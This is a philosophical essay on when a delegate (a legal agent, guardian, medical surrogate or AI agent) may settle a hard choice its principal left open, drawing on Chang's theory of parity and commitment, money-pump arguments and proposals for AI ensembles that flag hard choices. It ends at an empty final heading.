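# When someone acting for you may settle a hard choice you left open: agency law, fiduciary duty, medical surrogates and AI agents

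## Principals, delegates and choices that reasons leave open

People often act through others. A homeowner sells through a broker, a daughter tells a hospital how to treat a father who cannot speak for himself, and AI systems now shop, book and negotiate for their users. The person being represented is the principal, and the person or system acting for them is the delegate. Usually the delegate can follow an instruction or a preference that the principal has made clear. An open choice is one that neither covers and that depends on the principal's values rather than on facts the delegate could look up. Whether the delegate may make that choice, must ask, or must leave it alone depends a good deal on the kind of delegate and on why the choice is still open.

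### Extensions and substitutes

American law gives the word "agent" a narrow meaning. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) gives the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a digest of the case law for which DeMott served as reporter. A principal and a legal agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The control requirement mattered in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), where the sponsors of a California ballot measure tried to defend it in federal court as agents of the state after elected officials had declined to do so. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim, partly because nobody had the power to tell them what to argue. DeMott points out in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that economists and philosophers use the word more loosely. For an economist, an agent is anyone to whom another person delegates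 some decisions, and for a philosopher, it is anything with purposes and desires. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, and the term does not imply any legal status.

DeMott describes the legal agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute, because the principal keeps control. The principal can send new instructions halfway through the job or end the agent's authority. The agent must interpret the instructions as the principal would want at the time of acting. The agent's authority ends once the agent has notice of the principal's death, since there is no longer anyone to extend. DeMott's example of a substitute is a trustee, who holds property and must deal with it for someone else's benefit. Guardians, whom courts appoint to look after adults who have lost the capacity to decide (their wards), are also substitutes. A ward cannot choose, instruct or dismiss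 the guardian, whose powers come from the court, as Frolik (2007) explains in *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*

All of these people are fiduciaries, who have power over someone else's interests and owe that person loyalty and care, so loyalty does not distinguish them. Miller's *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* lists them alongside lawyers, doctors, parents and company directors.

A guardian may have to follow a person's tastes more closely than an agent does, so the two roles do not differ simply in how closely the agent must follow the principal's. Frolik imagines Pearl, who goes trekking in Nepal for a month and leaves her investments with an adviser, Ida. As Pearl's legal agent, Ida need only ask whether each trade falls within her authority and serves Pearl loyally, not whether Pearl would have made it. A guardian who followed the standard of substituted judgment, deciding as the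 ward would have decided, would have to hold back from buying even sound bonds if Pearl had rarely bought them. Frolik softens the contrast, because courts mostly judge a guardian's investments by a trustee's standard of prudence and look to the ward's own wishes over medical care and gifts. DeMott would also ask somewhat more of Ida, who must consider Pearl's present wishes when she interprets her instructions. But Pearl can overrule Ida when she comes home, and a ward has no such power over a guardian.

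Medical surrogates, who decide for patients who cannot, are harder to classify. Pope (2012) distinguishes five types by the source of their authority, including surrogates the patient names in a written directive, surrogates the patient names by telling the doctor, and guardians appointed by a court. A surrogate chosen by the patient gets her authority much as a legal agent does, but by the time she decides, the patient can no longer correct her. Bioethicists have built rival accounts on these two features. *The Medical Surrogate as Fiduciary Agent* (2021) describes one camp that sees the surrogate as the patient's agent, carrying out a will already formed, and another that sees her as a custodian who judges for herself what would protect the patient. The article faults both for overlooking how hard it can be to know patients' preferences. When a choice is open, the surrogate acts as a substitute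 because she cannot ask the patient. An AI agent is closer to an extension, whatever its legal status, because its user is usually awake and reachable by message.

### Lisbon or Barcelona

A choice can stay open even when everyone has the facts. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) describes such choices as ones in which one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other relevant respects, and neither seems to be at least as good as the other overall. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose the principal has read up on both and finds neither better. She may still not find them equally good, as the small-improvement test shows.

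Take 50 euros off the Lisbon trip, and suppose that she still does not think it better than Barcelona. The argument then runs:

1. For her, Lisbon is neither a better nor a worse holiday than Barcelona.
2. Lisbon with 50 euros off is better than Lisbon at full price.
3. Lisbon with 50 euros off is not better than Barcelona.
4. If the two cities were equally good, anything better than Lisbon would also be better than Barcelona, and so the discounted trip would be.
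5. It is not, so the two cities are not equally good.

The discount has to be large enough for her to care about, and it has to count towards the same thing throughout, which here is how good the holiday would be for her. Chang insists on fixing this "covering consideration" at the start, because otherwise the basis of comparison could change from one step to the next. A discount of 900 euros might well settle the choice, but the test requires only one real improvement that doesn't settle it.

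The argument depends heavily on the opening claim that neither city is better. Someone who privately much prefers Barcelona also won't switch for 50 euros off Lisbon, but her choice isn't hard. Testing a discount on each city in turn rules out this case. Suppose a traveller doesn't prefer either city even when it alone is 50 euros cheaper. She can't have preferred Barcelona all along, because she would then have preferred it at the lower price too. The same reasoning rules out a preference for Lisbon. Nor can she have valued the two equally, because either discount would then have decided the choice.

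She might still have a preference that she cannot detect. Chang first answers this with cases in which the chooser herself is the authority. A person tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. She then adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but she still finds neither tastier. No missing fact about the desserts explains this. The point is harder to make about careers and cities, because people do misjudge what a job or a place will be like. Chang extends it to them by arguing that practical certainty is enough for judging how two options compare. Wang notes that a minority of philosophers still think ignorance explains why all such choices are hard.

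Those who accept the test disagree about what relation it reveals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) sets out the main candidates, using Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Raz takes the two careers to be incomparable. John Broome thinks it is vague whether one is better, and James Griffin and Derek Parfit call such options roughly equal. Chang's answer is parity, meaning that the options are comparable and differ in value, but the difference favours neither. On all these readings, studying the principal's existing preferences more closely will not show that one option is better. The readings have different implications for what to do next. Chang objects, for example, that the vagueness reading would make an arbitrary decision rational in every such case, so the choice would not really be hard.

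### Four kinds of open choice

Parity is one explanation among several for a principal's silence. Suppose she tells her delegate to book her a week in Lisbon or Barcelona and says no more. She may firmly prefer Barcelona and have forgotten to mention it. She may be indifferent, so that a price difference of one euro would decide the matter. The cities may be on a par for her, so that she has no settled preference but may still care how the choice goes. Or she may not have foreseen that a strike would ground every flight to both cities, leaving her delegate to choose between the travel company's offers of a walking holiday in the Alps or a refund.

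Unforeseen questions are a normal part of delegation. Sitkoff (2013), writing on the risk that delegates will favour their own interests, observes that a principal can rarely say in advance what to do in every circumstance, and concludes that limiting the delegate's discretion is not an adequate remedy for that risk.

All four silences look the same to the delegate. Better information about the principal's existing preferences can resolve only the one where she forgot to mention a preference, because only in that case does an answer already exist. Her old bookings or her sister might reveal it. If she is indifferent, complete information would show the delegate that the choice does not matter to her, which is worth knowing, but not which city to book. If the cities are on a par, even a complete record of her preferences would contain no ranking of the two. Asking her can still help, because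 the question prompts her to make up her mind rather than report a preference she already has.

The walking holiday is the hardest case to classify. Her other preferences may imply an answer. If she hates both walking and cold, for example, the delegate has in effect found a preference she didn't mention. Where her other preferences imply nothing, her past behaviour may still support a decent guess about what she would want after some thought. But that is a guess about a preference she hasn't formed yet, so it can't be found in data about her existing preferences, however much there is.

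### A job offer that expires

An open choice can matter more than a week's holiday. Suppose the principal has asked a delegate to handle her correspondence while she is out of reach for two days. An employer in another city offers her a post with better pay and more interesting work, but taking it would mean moving away from her ageing mother and most of her friends. She applied for the post but never said whether she would accept. The offer lapses at six this evening, the employer refuses to extend it, and the delegate cannot reach her before then. The delegate cannot keep the choice open by doing nothing, because letting the offer lapse has the same effect as refusing it.

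Deadlines like this do occur. For *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks*, Avery, Jolls and colleagues (2007) surveyed law students who had applied to work for American federal judges. They found many "exploding offers" that left almost no time to answer. While one applicant was on a 35-minute flight to another interview, a judge left three voicemails. The judge made an offer in the first, urged a quick reply in the second, and withdrew the offer in the third.

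How a person may properly settle a choice depends partly on how serious it is. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to choose arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but says that tossing a coin often seems unfitting in a case like that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The job offer is more like the student's choice than the choice of holiday.

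### Predicting, picking and committing

Suppose the delegate accepts the job at ten to six. The email alone does not reveal what the delegate was doing.

The delegate may have predicted what the principal would choose and acted on that prediction. The evidence for a prediction can be about her in particular or about people in her position generally. Frolik remarks that if ninety percent of reasonable people in a ward's condition would end life support, a guardian who ends it has probably done what the ward would have done. He also grants that what most people would choose is no evidence of whether this ward would have chosen it.

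The choice may have been a case of picking, which is taking one option without a reason for preferring it to the other. The term comes from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. As Sunstein summarises their paper in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and pick when they are indifferent. *The Concept of Picking* uses a wider notion, in which a person has to rely on a process unrelated to reasons whenever reasons don't single out an option. The wider notion suits delegates better because it covers options on a par as well as equal ones. Chang reserves "picking" for equal options and says that a person who takes one of two options on a par, without putting herself behind it, drifts into it.

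Or the delegate may have been trying to commit. In Chang's theory, people commit by putting themselves behind an option and so giving themselves a new reason for it. Someone torn between law and philosophy, for example, might put herself behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy. A delegate who accepts the job in this spirit has chosen a new life over an old one for someone else.

A delegate may have no right to send the email even if it would choose well. The principal's sister may be able to predict her answer better than anyone else, but she still cannot accept a job for her uninvited. An assistant who started last week can, if the principal left a note telling him to accept any offer above a certain salary. He has what agency law calls actual authority, a power to bind the principal that rests on what he reasonably believes, from her note, she wants him to do. A guardian's authority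 comes from a court, and a trustee's usually comes from the private arrangement that set up the trust. The source of relatives' authority to decide for a patient is less clear. In *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, Brock (1996) argues that the grounds of their authority are more varied than people often suppose, and that they sometimes conflict. Those grounds can go unexamined while everyone agrees on who should speak for the patient and what the patient would have wanted. If there is a dispute about either, the family and doctors have to ask what entitles a particular relative to decide.

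## Philosophical arguments on settling another person's hard choice

If Chang is right about commitment, a delegate who accepts a job on the principal's behalf cannot make the commitment that the principal could have made by accepting it herself. Chang developed the theory for people choosing their own careers and partners, so applying it to delegates takes some further argument.

### How a person settles her own hard choice

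Suppose first that the principal is at home and reads the employer's email herself. In *Hard Choices*, Chang uses the term "given reasons" for reasons that do not depend on any act of will, and the principal's reasons for and against the job are of this kind. If she weighs them and finds the two lives on a par, her given reasons do not determine which to choose.

She can now commit to taking the job by willing one of its features, such as the interest of the new work, to be a reason for her to take it. That interest was already a reason, but Chang thinks that reasons differ by source as well as content, so the same fact can provide both a given reason and a second one that she creates by willing it. With the second reason, she may have most reason to take the job. Chang calls this theory hybrid voluntarism. It is voluntarist because the will can be a source of reasons, and hybrid because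 many reasons have other sources.

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) compares the act to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a word for "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" can decide that "glig" will mean that. Nothing about the word makes this the correct decision, but once she has made it, "glig" has that meaning for her.

A commitment creates a reason only where a person's given reasons don't determine which option they favour, or by how much. If they favour one option, a commitment can never give the person most reason to choose another. Chang imagines an oncologist who is close to developing a cancer vaccine when her boyfriend asks for one of her kidneys. She can gain a reason to donate by committing to him, but if her given reasons favour keeping the kidney, she still has most reason to keep it.

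By committing, the principal also shapes who she is. She becomes someone with a special reason to pursue interesting work, while another person with the same options might have committed to staying near her mother. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, uses this idea to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach, a difference that seems to "express who we are".

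She doesn't have to commit. She might drift into the job because it is the easiest option, or because it would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, since neither option goes against her given reasons. A drifter chooses intentionally but gains no new reason for the option she chose.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can create reasons in this way. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, examines one of Chang's arguments that people can. People often go on deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better, and this seems reasonable, whereas it would be silly to go on deliberating between two identical cans of beans. Chang explains the difference by saying that people in the first case have stopped looking for reasons and started creating them. Elson replies that people also deliberate sensibly when one option is plainly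 ahead. He once found what looked like the best travel insurance, kept searching, and then bought that policy with more confidence that he wasn't wasting money. He adds that it isn't sensible to deliberate for long between two bunches of bananas, one larger and one riper, even if neither is better. Elson concludes that the benefits and drawbacks of further thought explain when people should continue deliberating.

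His reply weakens that argument, but Chang has another that does not rely on deliberation. Committing to a partner seems to give a person special reasons, such as a reason to give the partner a kidney. She argues that no ordinary mental state could explain this, because people cannot decide to believe or desire something the way they can decide to commit, and merely intending to do something, such as cut off a thumb, gives them no reason to do it.

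### Whether a delegate can commit for her

Suppose the principal can't be reached, and her sister, acting as her delegate, tries to commit on her behalf to the interest of the new work. On Chang's view the sister must fail, because reasons that come from a person's will hold only for that person. The sister might give herself a reason to help with the move, but the two lives the principal is choosing between would still be on a par.

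Chang argues that willed reasons are private. Suppose you could will that Harry's need for a kidney not be a reason for me to donate mine, while I willed that it be one. If both acts succeeded, the same fact would both be and not be a reason for me. That is impossible, so you have no such power over my reasons.

This argument proves less than Chang needs. It rules out giving two people equal and unrestricted power over one person's reasons, but not letting the sister's will count only until the principal expresses her own. Agency law already ranks instructions this way, since a principal can always overrule her agent. The better objection is that the principal's new reason is supposed to exist because she herself has committed to the work, and her sister's commitment to it is a different fact.

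Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a talk in which Chang distinguished predicting how a person would commit from that person's actually committing. Chang was discussing machines, but the distinction applies equally to a sister. Even if the sister predicted correctly, the principal would come home to the job she would have chosen, but she would lack the extra reason she would have given herself by committing to it. She could still commit to the job on hearing the news, but by then the other life would no longer be open to her.

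One could reply that people often authorise others to bind them. If the sister has authority to accept, the principal now has a contract and an employer who has stopped looking for anyone else, and both give her reasons to turn up. Chang can explain these reasons without supposing that anyone committed. A promise, unlike a commitment, needs another person to take it up, and it triggers a reason that was available all along: if you promise to do something, you have a reason to do it. Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers?* defines normative powers as capacities to create reasons by "willing or say-so". Authorisation lets the sister's say-so trigger reasons for the principal, but this only binds her to the contract, which would bind her just as firmly if her sister had tossed a coin before signing.

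Before leaving, the principal could commit to standing behind whatever her sister chose, which would come closer to making a commitment through someone else. Chang's theory seems to allow this, because it lets commitments be general, as when someone commits to a partner's interests without listing them. The sister would then determine what the commitment favoured, but the commitment would still be an act of the principal's will. A note asking the sister to deal with any letters is not evidence that the principal made such a commitment.

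Parents seem to offer a better example, but they influence the reasons and values with which a child later chooses rather than committing for the child. A mother who fills the house with music may give her daughter excellent reasons to become a musician, but the daughter has no obligation to play, and on Chang's view any commitment is still hers to make.

Elson explores a view that gives such influence more importance. If all reasons come from desires, then anything that changes a person's desires, such as therapy or a house move, also changes her reasons. Someone who moves to the countryside for the space may come to love rural life, or to hate commuting. By accepting the job, the sister would start a similar process in the principal, but she could hardly predict how it would end. Unlike a small child, the principal also already has values, and the move might displace some of them.

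The principal might also endorse the choice later. If she comes home, reads the contract and takes up the new work wholeheartedly, she makes a real commitment, but it is her own and begins only then. (Agency law can backdate the legal effect of her approval, but that again concerns only what binds her.) Her endorsement would not show that accepting was better than refusing, because she might have embraced life near her mother just as warmly if the offer had lapsed. Elson thinks that on the desire-based view, a change in a person's reasons stands even if the process that produced it was impermissible. The principal could then have good reason both to keep the job and to resent how she got it.

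None of these cases shows one person committing for another in Chang's sense. This need not trouble someone who rejects voluntarism, because on their view there was no special act that the sister failed to perform. They may still object that the decision belonged to the principal, and that objection doesn't depend on where reasons come from.

### The dispute over picking

Even if the sister cannot commit for the principal, she can still pick. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that settling a hard choice by flipping a coin is "never intrinsically permissible", meaning never permissible on the basis of how the options relate to each other. She allows a coin flip when the chooser is uncertain, the options are incomparable, or a vague concept leaves it indeterminate which to choose.

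The background to this rule is a scheme in *Hard Choices* that matches each relation between options to a fitting response. If one option is better, a rational person chooses it. If they are equally good, she picks. If they are incomparable, she can only plump for one, which Chang regards as an arbitrary act outside rational agency. Tossing a coin between options on a par therefore wrongly treats them as equally good.

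The word "intrinsically" leaves delegates considerable room, because Chang's examples of extrinsic grounds include saving time, which is usually why a principal delegates a task. Chang thinks that even choosing a toaster oven can be a hard choice, but a delegate told to buy one can simply pick one to save its principal time. Convenience is a much weaker justification for tossing a coin over the job.

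Other philosophers reject the rule itself, including Wang, who would allow an arbitrary choice between the two holidays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more general grounds for permitting such a choice. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no available option is better. Joseph Raz holds that reason determines which options are eligible and the will chooses among them. Chang objects that an option may count as "not worse" merely because nobody can compare it with the alternative, and she denies that this makes choosing it rational. Her objection has force against incomparable options but not against options on a par, which by her own account people can compare.

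Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that even if parity exists, the reasons for the option a person takes do not outweigh the reasons for the other. The outcome depends on her will, and Boot thinks it is as arbitrary as a choice between incomparable options. Chang's later work on commitment offers an answer, since a person who commits gains a further reason. But Chang also says it makes no sense to ask what reason someone has to will one consideration rather than another to be a reason. Reasons do not guide the choice of what to commit to, just as they do not determine how a coin lands, but the important difference is that the commitment is the chooser's own act.

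That difference disappears for the principal when her sister acts. Whether the sister commits wholeheartedly to the new job or tosses a coin, the principal's reasons do not guide the choice and she does not make it by her own will. A coin toss even has an advantage over many picks, because no one's tastes influence the result. If the sister always picks what she would like for herself, the principal's life will gradually come to suit the sister.

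Those who permit picking can still treat the job differently from the toaster. Elson observes that most people would not roll a die between two houses, even after deciding that neither was better. He argues that more thought is worthwhile when the stakes are high, because the chooser may have compared the houses badly or missed a third. A delegate should therefore work harder on the job decision than on the toaster, but may still pick in the end. Chang would say that more work by the delegate cannot supply what is missing.

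### What rival accounts of hardness imply for delegates

All this assumes that the options are on a par. The other explanations of hard choices give a delegate different things to do.

John Broome explains such cases as vagueness. One can compare the same Barcelona trip with Lisbon trips ranging from full price to almost free. Barcelona is better when Lisbon is full price, Lisbon is better when it is almost free, and neither is clearly better at some prices in between. Broome argues that at those prices it is neither true nor false that Lisbon is better, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man of middling height is tall. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that one option is better than a second, and not false that the second is better than the first, then the second is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples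 to this principle. Recent defenders of the vagueness view argue instead that it is simpler, because vagueness is familiar from elsewhere and parity would be an additional relation.

Elson's version of the vagueness view implies that if a delegate books Lisbon, no one can truly say it should have booked Barcelona instead. The delegate must still limit itself to trips that would be best on at least one acceptable way of making the principal's values precise. It also has a reason to ask her, since she can make them precise herself by saying how much Gaudí is worth to her.

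A cautious delegate may be tempted to compromise. Suppose Valencia falls between Lisbon and Barcelona on both price and architecture, and neither city is better than Valencia overall. Sen's rule permits Valencia, but the philosopher Isaac Levi would exclude it because he requires an admissible option to be best in at least one relevant respect. His view is less convincing if Valencia is nearly as cheap as Lisbon and its architecture is nearly as rich as Barcelona's. Even so, a delegate that always compromises may keep choosing trips that aren't the best in any respect its principal cares about.

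Donald Regan argues that of any two sufficiently well-described things, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. A choice is hard, on his view, because the chooser doesn't know which of these is true. The delegate should then investigate and follow the evidence. It may be better placed to decide than its principal, who could be mistaken about how the two lives compare. Asking her would still matter as a source of information or a mark of respect, but not because her answer would make one option better. On Chang's theory, by contrast, no amount of expertise about the principal could replace her decision. Of these accounts, the one that explains hard choices by ignorance is therefore the most favourable to confident delegates. The main objection to it is the small-improvement test.

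Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses how options compare in terms of the preferences a person may rationally have. One option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if a person may rationally prefer either. If Barcelona and Lisbon are on a par and the principal has formed a preference for Barcelona, her delegate can follow that preference and cannot tell her that it is mistaken. Before she forms a preference, the delegate could book Lisbon without violating any requirement of reason, but it would be wrong to present its own permissible preference as hers.

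This approach settles some choices even without the principal's preference, as in a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a travel company sells two mystery holidays and will toss one coin to decide both destinations. The first holiday goes to Lisbon on heads and Barcelona on tails, with a 50-euro credit either way. The second goes to Barcelona on heads and Lisbon on tails, with no credit. Hare thinks one should take the credit. Other philosophers disagree, because however the coin lands, the trip with the credit is no better than the trip to the other city without it. Rabinowicz's analysis supports Hare. Both holidays give an even chance of each city, so one should want the credit whether one prefers Lisbon or Barcelona. A delegate can therefore buy the first holiday without knowing which city its principal would prefer.

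### Permissible swaps that add up to a loss

Permission to pick causes trouble when choices come in sequence. Suppose a delegate holds a booking for Barcelona with a 50-euro credit, and the travel company offers to exchange it for Lisbon. The two are on a par, so the delegate accepts. A week later the company offers to exchange Lisbon for Barcelona without the credit. These are also on a par, so the delegate accepts again. The principal is back to her original Barcelona holiday but 50 euros worse off, although each swap was permissible on its own. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because someone could repeat it to keep taking her money.

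The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses to the version in which a person switches between careers. Broome sees no puzzle if she has repudiated her earlier choice, since people change their minds. A delegate can seldom give this answer, because the principal never chose Lisbon and so never repudiated it. If the delegate has changed its own mind, that is no reason for the principal to pay 50 euros.

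Nien-hê Hsieh argues that the reasons that make a career worth choosing also count against constantly switching, because a career succeeds only if someone keeps at it. This reply works for the principal's job, including when a delegate is tempted to accept it one day and resign the next. It is much weaker for a holiday, which is no worse if the booking changes twice before departure.

Chang answers that someone who commits to Lisbon has a new reason to keep it, so the second swap is no longer permissible. But only the person who commits gains this reason, so a delegate's commitment gives the principal none. The protection is incomplete even for someone choosing for herself. In *Hard Choices* Chang says that a person can undo a commitment "even in the next moment", and distinguishes commitment from what decision theorists call resolute choice, which takes account of past choices and binds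 later ones. Anders Herlitz adds a formal objection. Theories like Chang's, in which the chooser consults given reasons first and something else second, violate basic contraction consistency, the principle that an option acceptable in a larger set should remain acceptable when some of the others are removed. He argues that this violation makes money pumps possible again, though extra conditions on the second step might prevent them.

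The diagnosis is different if the options have a ranking that is vague or unknown. If Lisbon is worse than Barcelona with the credit, the first swap was a loss. Otherwise Lisbon is at least as good, which makes it better than Barcelona without the credit, so the second swap was a loss. If the ranking is unknown, the delegate made at least one mistake and couldn't tell which. If it is vague, at least one swap was a mistake on every way of making the principal's values precise, though there may be no fact about which one. Similarly, on Rabinowicz's account, no single permissible preference could support both swaps.

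A delegate can avoid the loss by resolute choice: it keeps a record of what it has given up and refuses to end up with anything worse. If it has swapped Barcelona with the credit for Lisbon, it turns down Barcelona without the credit, even though it could have chosen either Lisbon or Barcelona without the credit if those had been its first options. The delegate needs only the record and this rule to do so, and doesn't have to make a commitment on anyone's behalf.

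The rule has its own drawback when the same trade-off keeps coming up. Suppose the delegate books the principal's trains, and paying anything from 20 to 60 euros to save an hour leaves the fast and slow trains on a par for her. One week it pays 50 euros to save an hour, and the next week it accepts an extra hour to save 30 euros. Each booking is permissible, but over the two weeks she has spent 20 euros and saved no time. If an hour is worth as much to her on one trip as on the other, the delegate can prevent this only by refusing, after the first booking, to give up an hour for less than 50 euros. If it then gives up an hour for 52 euros, it must not pay more than 52 to save an hour later.

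After two bookings, the delegate is treating the principal's time as worth between 50 and 52 euros an hour. She never chose that figure, and different offers in the first fortnight could have put it near 25. Her reasons permitted each choice, but together the choices have become a policy for her future journeys. The delegate could show her the figure and ask once whether she wants to keep it, instead of asking her about every train.

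## Philosophical arguments on AI systems facing hard choices

The delegate that books the principal's trains ends up putting a price on an hour of her time. Many automated systems have similar trade-off rates built in from the start. In Wang's example, a self-driving car's planning software scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best weighted total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that they express a defensible view about how to distribute risk.

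A principal who finds two options on a par has no exact weights to give an AI system. Wang argues that current AI agents can neither tell that the choice is hard nor settle it the way a person can.

### Scores and shortlists

Suppose a booking program rates Barcelona 9 for beauty and 4 for savings, and Lisbon 6 for beauty and 8 for savings. If each consideration has a weight of 0.5, Lisbon wins by 7.0 to 6.5. With other ratings the totals could tie, but those are the only possible results, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such totals assume what decision theorists call completeness, which means that for every pair of options, either one is better or they are equal. A hard choice violates completeness, so the program will rank Lisbon first even for a principal who finds neither city better. Wang calls this the identification problem.

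Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same fact to argue more broadly that AI cannot resolve hard choices, however capable it becomes. He argues against the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If options can be on a par, no such signal fully represents what people value. But this argument only rules out representing a person's values with one utility function, and a program can contain several, as in Wang's proposal.

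A program can also compare options without adding up scores, by using Pareto optimisation. It discards any option that another option beats on one objective and at least matches on the rest, then returns the remaining options as a shortlist. Lisbon and Barcelona both make the shortlist, but so do the options in many easy choices. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options make the shortlist because the cake is better in one respect. The shortlist also doesn't distinguish hard choices from indifference. If a shopper is choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, the program returns both bundles whether the shopper is exactly indifferent or finds the choice hard.

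Shortlists are still useful when people make the final decision. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers across the United States. They identified the policies that others outperformed, and left policymakers to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for a fairer geographic spread.

Wang also rejects a system's own hesitation as a sign of a hard choice. Researchers can measure hesitation by how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the available actions, and a 50/50 split indicates that it strongly favours neither. But the system may split its probabilities because it lacks information or because the options are equally good.

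### Language models and the label "hard"

A language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona doesn't have to add up scores, and it can explain at length why the choice is hard. Wang replies that the model is only playing the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and has no objective of its own, such as enjoying the wine or saving money. Its training may have balanced accuracy against other goals, but developers made that trade-off beforehand with a reward function that again produced a single score.

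This reply matters less for delegates than for a general theory of choice. A human travel agent doesn't expect to drink the wine either. If a language model can charge the principal's card, she will end up in one city or the other, whether or not a decision theorist would say the model chose it. To know when to ask her, the model only has to recognise that the choice is hard for her.

Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to label hard choices from human judgements, but doubts that anyone could collect the right data. A record that someone went to Lisbon doesn't show whether she preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it by deliberating. Researchers could offer "incommensurable" as a survey answer, but respondents would need to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. A panel of experts could make these distinctions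 but would not represent the public.

These obstacles are serious for a model that must label choices for a whole population. An AI agent with one principal has an easier task because it can give her the small-improvement test directly. The test requires no philosophical vocabulary, but the agent has to interrupt her to use it.

### An ensemble with different weights

Wang suggests an ensemble, a system containing several scoring models with slightly different weights. Each set of weights represents one permissible way of trading off the objectives. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the preference rankings open to one person with the members of a jury. Most ensembles take a vote, but Wang's prefers an option only when all the models score it highest. If they disagree, the system marks the choice as hard.

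Two models are enough to show how this works:

| Weight on beauty | Weight on savings | Barcelona | Lisbon | Lisbon with savings raised from 8 to 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6.75 |

The first model ranks Lisbon higher and the second ranks Barcelona higher, so the ensemble marks the choice as hard. Both models rank the cheaper Lisbon trip above the original one, but only the first ranks it above Barcelona, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. A big enough improvement would bring the two rankings into agreement, since Lisbon would win on both sets of weights if its rating for savings rose above 11.

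The example also eases a worry that Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) raise in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. They expect parity to be difficult for machines to learn because it isn't transitive. Barcelona can be on a par with both Lisbon trips even though one of them is better than the other. They conclude that people would have to label pairs of options, which would make the training data very complex. But the ensemble in the example produces the same pattern from ratings of single trips.

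Their other warning still applies, because the ratings themselves are hard to get right. Value often doesn't rise in proportion to anything a program can measure. A tenth car adds far less to its owner's life than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless as a machine. A program could not work out that Barcelona deserves a rating of 9 by counting Gaudí's buildings.

Someone must also decide which weights to include. If the weights on beauty ran only from 0.5 to 0.55, Lisbon would win throughout, and the system would never tell the principal that the choice was hard. If her exact weight were 0.65 but the designers didn't know it, the two models in the table would still disagree, even though she would prefer Barcelona. Wang distinguishes the ensemble, which assumes that no single set of weights is correct, from robust optimisation, which assumes that one set is correct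 and protects against uncertainty about it. But the models' disagreement looks the same in both cases, so it is evidence of a hard choice only if there is independent reason to think that the principal could permissibly adopt either set.

### Changing the system's objectives

If the ensemble works, the system correctly marks the choice between the cities as hard. It could then toss a coin or drop one of its models, but Wang would not count either as resolving the choice. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as moving, through deliberation, from having no preference to having one. A person does this by reconsidering her priorities, so an AI system would have to revise its own objectives. Some experimental systems can modify their reward functions, but they do so through procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang calls this difficulty the resolution problem and treats the absence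 of anything closer to human self-revision as a fact about current technology.

Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion from Chang's theory that people create reasons by committing. They argue that robots have no will to exercise and no personal authority for others to respect, so a robot's choice does not create a new reason the way a promise does. They also doubt that designers can commit in advance on a robot's behalf. A designer can program a robot to always prefer one kind of option to another, but the robot then no longer treats that choice as hard, and new hard choices appear elsewhere, for example when the rejected option improves. They compare designers to outsiders who try to make a meeting's decision before the meeting is held.

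They are almost as sceptical about relying on users, who they think would have to take control each time, perhaps by having a delivery robot stop and phone the user. But a general commitment, of the kind Chang allows, would spare users some of these calls. Someone who commits to beauty over savings for all this year's holidays has already settled the choice about the slightly cheaper Lisbon trip.

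Wang is unsure that engineers should build a system that resolves hard choices, even if they could. A system that can revise its objectives might come to pursue goals that people reject, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. It may be difficult to allow a little revision without allowing too much. But sometimes there is no time to consult a person and a random choice seems inappropriate, so the system would have to resolve the choice itself. Wang also suggests that randomising partly releases a system from accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the system's internal states and what it does. If some AI systems should ever be accountable for hard choices, they would therefore need to resolve them. Whether any should be accountable is a large assumption, and the argument is doubtful even if we grant it, because a person who tosses a coin over someone else's job is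 still accountable for deciding to toss it.

The resolution problem also matters less for a delegate than for a system that chooses on its own behalf. Even if a machine could rethink its priorities, it would form its own preference rather than the principal's, just as the principal's sister would.

### Returning hard choices to people

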